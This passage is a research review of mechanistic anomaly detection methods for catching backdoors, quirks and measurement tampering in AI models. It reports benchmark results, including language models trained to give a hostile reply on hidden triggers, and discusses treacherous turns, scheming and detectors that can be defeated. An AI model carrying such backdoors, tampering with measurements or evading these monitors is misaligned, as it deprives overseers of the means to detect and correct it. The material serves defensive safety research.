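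Sentiment is the clearest failure, because Llama had learned the quirk well and the labels hadn't shifted much, yet the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored only 0.541 and both SAE detectors scored below 0.5. On Mistral, the online detectors averaged 0.488. Some information for detecting the quirk was available, since quantum entropy reached 0.789 on Llama and 0.975 on Mistral, and the best attribution-based detector reached 0.741 on Llama. But only an online detector could catch a treacherous turn the first time it happened, and most of the online detectors missed this quirk.

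In its second update, EleutherAI describes Llama as "still unambiguously quirky" on the tasks where detection was hard. By its own measure, this is true of only two of these five tasks, Population and Sentiment. Those two are enough to support its more cautious claim that a model can develop practically important anomalous behavior without these methods reliably detecting it.

### What the detectors responded to

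To find out why Llama was harder, EleutherAI measured how far apart the two characters were in the activations at each layer:

S = (squared distance between the Alice and Bob averages) / (total variance)

This S is unrelated to the S in attribution patching. If the squared distance between the two averages is 4 and the total variance is 100, S is 0.04. At S = 0.01, the distance between the two averages is only a tenth of the typical distance between a question and the overall average.

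This number predicted the success of the Mahalanobis distance very well. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, though SciQ was a notable exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral. It was also less confident in its answers on the non-arithmetic tasks, and it leaned more toward the correct answer even when the prompt had a Bob-like name.

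It isn't very surprising that a detector based on distance works when the distance is large. More worryingly, the model's behavior was a poor guide to the separation. EleutherAI found that the same measure calculated on the model's outputs explained at most 18% of the variation in S. A model can evidently change its answers a good deal while its average activations barely move. Nobody could calculate S before relying on a detector, because that requires knowing which questions are Bob's. EleutherAI also tried the variance of the model's outputs, which needs no such labels, but it explained only 21% of the variation in S.

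The high scores also warrant caution. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks where Mistral failed to learn the quirk, yet quantum entropy still scored 1.000 on it. The detector must have separated the two groups of names even though the model answered both in much the same way. The model may have represented which group a name belonged to without making much use of it. If so, some of the excellent arithmetic scores could have the same explanation, which would make them weaker evidence that detectors can recognize a different way of reaching an answer.

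Johnston and colleagues concluded that MAD might be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better tests. An earlier study had found outlier detection easier on larger models, but they found it harder on the more capable model. With only two models, they couldn't tell whether this was a trend.

By then, EleutherAI had already announced at the end of the second update that it was "deprioritising work on MAD for the time being", because the results hadn't been particularly promising and Llama's weak quirks explained only some of the failures. It said it might return to the problem if it found a compelling and significantly new approach.

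## What became of the other projects and of ARC's theory?

After the 2024 post, Jenner and other researchers found that detectors that read activations can be defeated. At ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, Keenan and colleagues presented a method that doesn't use activations. They ask whether the trusted inputs can account for what the model does on a new input, which is close to ARC's question of whether an explanation of the trusted behavior still covers a new case.

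### Detecting backdoors by changing the weights

Their method, functional attribution, relies on small changes to a model's weights. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, a change that damages this mechanism should make the model worse at both. If the mechanisms differ, a change may make the model worse at only one.

The detector records the model's own answer to every trusted and test input, so it doesn't need the correct answers. It then changes the weights in 1,000 or 2,000 small steps. Each step adds random noise, but also pulls the weights toward good performance on a separate set of trusted inputs and back toward their original values, so the changed model stays similar to the original.

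After each step, the detector measures the loss on every input, which here means how improbable the original answer is under the altered model. This gives each input a series of losses. The detector then calculates the correlation between the test input's series and each trusted input's series. The basic version averages these correlations and treats the test input as suspicious if the average is low.

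For example, suppose there are four steps and a trusted input has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A normal input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, because each of its losses is twice as large. An anomalous input with losses of 5, 1, 1 and 5 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted input.

For image classifiers, the best online version averages an input's correlations with the trusted images in each class separately and keeps the highest average, since a normal picture of an airplane only needs to behave like other pictures of airplanes. It also uses a stricter correlation that penalizes differences in the size of the losses. The normal input in the example scores only 0.4 under this measure, because its losses are twice as large as the trusted input's. The penalty can still help with detection because losses on backdoored inputs tend to be unusually high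 and variable when the weights change. The stricter measure did better than ordinary correlation on two of the four image datasets and slightly worse on the other two.

Keenan and colleagues argue that this works because a backdoor must preserve normal behavior. Some changes to the weights quickly make the model worse on trusted inputs, while others barely affect its performance on them. A backdoor that depended on changes of the first kind would probably reduce normal accuracy, and standard tests would reveal it. A stealthy backdoor must therefore depend mostly on changes of the second kind, which they call "flat" directions.

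The mathematical version says that the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

Here g and g′ describe how the loss on each input responds to small changes in the weights, H measures how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings that control how far the weights move. For example, if a model has two weights, H is 9 for the first and 0 for the second, and β = γ = 1, then the matrix in the middle multiplies the first weight's contribution by 1/10 and the second's by 1. If a trusted input has g = (2, 0) and a normal input has g′ = (3, 0), their covariance is 0.6 and their correlation is 1. For a backdoored input with g′ = (0, 3), both are 0. A backdoored input with g′ = (1, 3) would still have a correlation of only about 0.1, so the separation doesn't need to be perfect.

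The researchers checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate H in full. Clean inputs had 90% of their sensitivity in 208 directions, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. However, the quantity that has to exceed 1 for detection to succeed was only 1.15. The approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks, and the researchers say that larger models may behave differently.

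It is also unclear whether the argument applies to scheming. An attacker adds a backdoor to a model without changing its ordinary behavior. But a scheming model's good behavior in training would come from strategic reasoning, so the weights behind this reasoning might affect normal answers too, in which case they wouldn't have to lie in flat directions.

### How well did it detect backdoors?

On images, the researchers used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They scored each defense with a rating:

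(drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

If a defense cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and normal accuracy from 93% to 91%, its rating is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94. A defense that does nothing gets 0.5, so that is the baseline for reading the scores.

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best online version averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven older defenses. The other two online versions averaged 0.89 and 0.91. But against one attack on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, two of the three online versions scored 0.50, the same as no defense, while three older defenses scored above 0.95. An offline version, which also compares the test inputs with one another, averaged 0.97. It probably benefits from having many examples of the same backdoor in the batch, as EleutherAI's quantum entropy did.

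When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the best online version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best older defense, and the offline version reached 0.70. Part of the drop may come from how the rating works, since even a perfect defense scores 0.70 if sparse poisoning produces a backdoor that works only 40% of the time. But the advantage over older methods was clearly much smaller here.

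The researchers also chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest score, which requires knowing which inputs were backdoored. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison is fair, but both methods would probably score lower in practice. They suggest instead setting the threshold to give a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 5%, on trusted data.

For language models, they used AUROC, which needs no threshold. They trained Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed hostile reply when a tag appeared in the prompt. They also trained Gemma on a contextual backdoor, where the prompt included a short biography of the user and the model gave the hostile reply if the user was a software engineer.

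| Backdoor | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The result on the contextual backdoor is the most impressive. The model had to infer the user's job from the biography, so no single word or tag revealed the trigger, and the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing.

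The test has a weakness of its own, because every anomalous answer was the same short hostile sentence, while the normal answers were ordinary helpful replies. Functional attribution measures the loss on the words of the answer, so the series may have differed partly because the answers did. A simple search for the hostile sentence would also have caught every case, whereas MAD is meant for cases where good and bad outputs look alike.

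### Tests on other anomalies

In EleutherAI's quirky models, normal and anomalous answers look alike, since both characters answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues tried the offline version on the addition task, using only Alice's questions as trusted data, and it separated Bob's questions from Alice's perfectly. The questions clustered first by answer and then by character, so the detector was detecting more than the answer.

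This adds less than it seems to, because the trusted and test questions were equally hard, so the detector never had to distinguish anomalies from normal questions that were merely harder. The prompts also named the characters, which could have given the detector an easy clue. Johnston and colleagues had already reached perfect scores on arithmetic with harder test questions and many more names. A test on Sentiment or Population, where EleutherAI's detectors had mostly failed on Llama, would be much more informative.

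The results on adversarial images are more relevant to the 2024 post, because Jenner and his coauthors had suggested adversarial examples as a better stand-in for scheming than backdoors are. On a standard image classifier, the offline version had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 on four kinds of attack. The Mahalanobis distance had scored about 0.8 in EleutherAI's brief test on a standard classifier, though the setups differed.

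The researchers also showed that a modified version can detect images unlike those the model was trained on. With a classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the online version scored 0.865 on fairly similar images and 0.904 on very different ones. The best standard method scored 0.906 and 0.930. For MAD, however, a higher score isn't clearly better, because an unfamiliar image may be harmless, and a detector that flags every unfamiliar one has the problem that Filan and Xu discussed. In the backdoor tests, the clean inputs came from the same source as the trusted ones, so those tests don't show whether functional attribution can ignore harmless unfamiliar inputs while catching a backdoor.

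When a language model had two backdoors, inputs that triggered one formed a separate group from inputs that triggered the other. So someone investigating a long list of flagged inputs might be able to sort them by cause and examine a few from each group, much as Taylor had suggested.

Functional attribution is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On images, the researchers could cut the number of steps from 2,000 to about 250 with little loss. They propose running a fast activation detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. But if the detector does little better than guessing, as the Mahalanobis distance did on the contextual backdoor, it would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing attacks.

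It also needs trusted data that is actually normal, although not much of it. Fifty trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 on one backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the basic version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. That is encouraging because Christiano had worried about a small share of bad cases in the trusted data, but the researchers tested this on only one image backdoor.

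### Measurement tampering without failed attempts

Daniels, who co-wrote the 2024 post, later returned to Redwood's tampering benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the problem that a classifier trained only on trusted data could learn either "the diamond is there" or "the measurements look good".

Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), tries to learn both. It trains two classifiers to give the right answers on the trusted data, then takes a batch of unlabeled, untrusted inputs. Suppose the batch has 200 inputs, and the user assumes that the two ideas give different answers on at least 10% of them. ACE picks the 20 inputs on which the classifiers are already most likely to disagree and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those 20 only. This is meant to turn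 a slight initial difference between the classifiers into two distinct concepts.

For tampering, the researchers let the classifiers disagree in only one direction. The measurements can look good when the diamond is gone, but in these tasks nobody tampers when the diamond is safe. This restriction also identifies the classifier that tracks the diamond, because that one should output "no" when the two disagree.

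Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on the diamonds and the generated stories, using models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. "Probing for evidence of tampering", the older method that learns from failed tampering, did best on both, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds and clearly beat the simpler baselines on the stories. The older method scored higher than Roger and colleagues had reported. Daniels and colleagues suspect this is due to random differences in how the underlying models were trained, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

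ACE's main advantage is that it doesn't use the individual measurements in the untrusted data, so it could work on an AI careful enough never to leave a failed attempt behind. This partly answers the objection that specialized methods will beat generic ones. The specialized method did perform better, but on the diamonds ACE did only slightly worse without the extra information.

ACE also depends on an assumption about how much of the data will show disagreement. About 10% of the untrusted data were fake positives, and the researchers had set ACE's minimum disagreement rate to 10%. In their experiments on other image and text tasks, a version set to 50% did poorly when the true rate was lower. They found a way to estimate the rate from unlabeled data, but they used the true answers to help choose its cutoff and call it "somewhat ad-hoc". ACE is also an offline method that needs plenty of anomalies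 in the batch.

The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, since nothing forces the second concept to be the one people care about. The researchers didn't try the function correctness task, on which every method in Redwood's study had fallen well short. Daniels and colleagues still write that they are excited about using ACE to monitor untrusted models in deployment.

### ARC's theory after 2024

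ARC's priorities have changed a great deal since 2022, when it was spending about a third of its research time on defining heuristic arguments and another third on using them for MAD. It was working on backdoor detection in the special case where a fairly simple heuristic argument already predicts how much a model's output varies on trusted data. The other main problem was finding explanations for what a real model does, and Christiano thought there was a good chance this would prove impossible.

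David Matolcsi focused on that problem in his 2025 critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. At the time, ARC planned to give an explanation-finding algorithm a fixed amount of computing power and let it build an explanation bit by bit. The algorithm would have to decide which features of the model's behavior deserved the most effort, which Matolcsi calls "capacity allocation". He argued that nobody could explain anything interesting without solving this problem, which seemed extremely hard and which nobody knew how to solve. A later reply to the critique says that ARC had no clear view in 2025, and that its plan has since become much more concrete and no longer seems to need capacity allocation.

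In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman reports that ARC has reorganized its work around a new goal, which is to understand a network's outputs better than is possible with random sampling. He says this has led to ARC's fastest progress since he first interned there in 2022. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants to calculate the average from the weights instead.

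For example, suppose a very small network calculates y = 3a + 4b and outputs y if y is positive and 0 otherwise, where a and b are independent random inputs from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then y has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. We can then calculate the average output without running the network: it is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. ARC's algorithm does something similar for larger networks, calculating summary statistics such as the mean and variance one layer at a time.

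This could matter for safety because some failures are too rare to find by sampling. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the model's internal structure and then train the model to reduce that probability.

By mid-2026, ARC had published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which one of its researchers describes this plan in a personal capacity. He lists five ingredients and marks the last, MAD, as optional. He thinks MAD would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but says that nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't describe how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly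 set MAD aside for now while they try to understand why models perform well.

ARC's theory hasn't produced an anomaly detector that anyone could run on the quirky models or Redwood's tasks. The layer-by-layer algorithm estimates an average over many inputs, but a detector has to judge individual inputs. The algorithm's accuracy is also guaranteed only on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that can make the estimate badly wrong, and ARC would have to find this structure and include it in the calculation. The same researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

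Even a successful version of ARC's method might not work with the existing benchmarks. ARC plans to watch a model throughout training and record each new structure as it forms, because the structure could be too hard to find in the finished weights. The benchmarks mostly provide only a finished model, so researchers would also have to supply its training history.

At least one person outside ARC has tried to state the problem precisely. *MAD Agenda*, an undated research proposal, aims to define MAD and offer mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. Its author planned to recruit collaborators after making headway on defining the problems.
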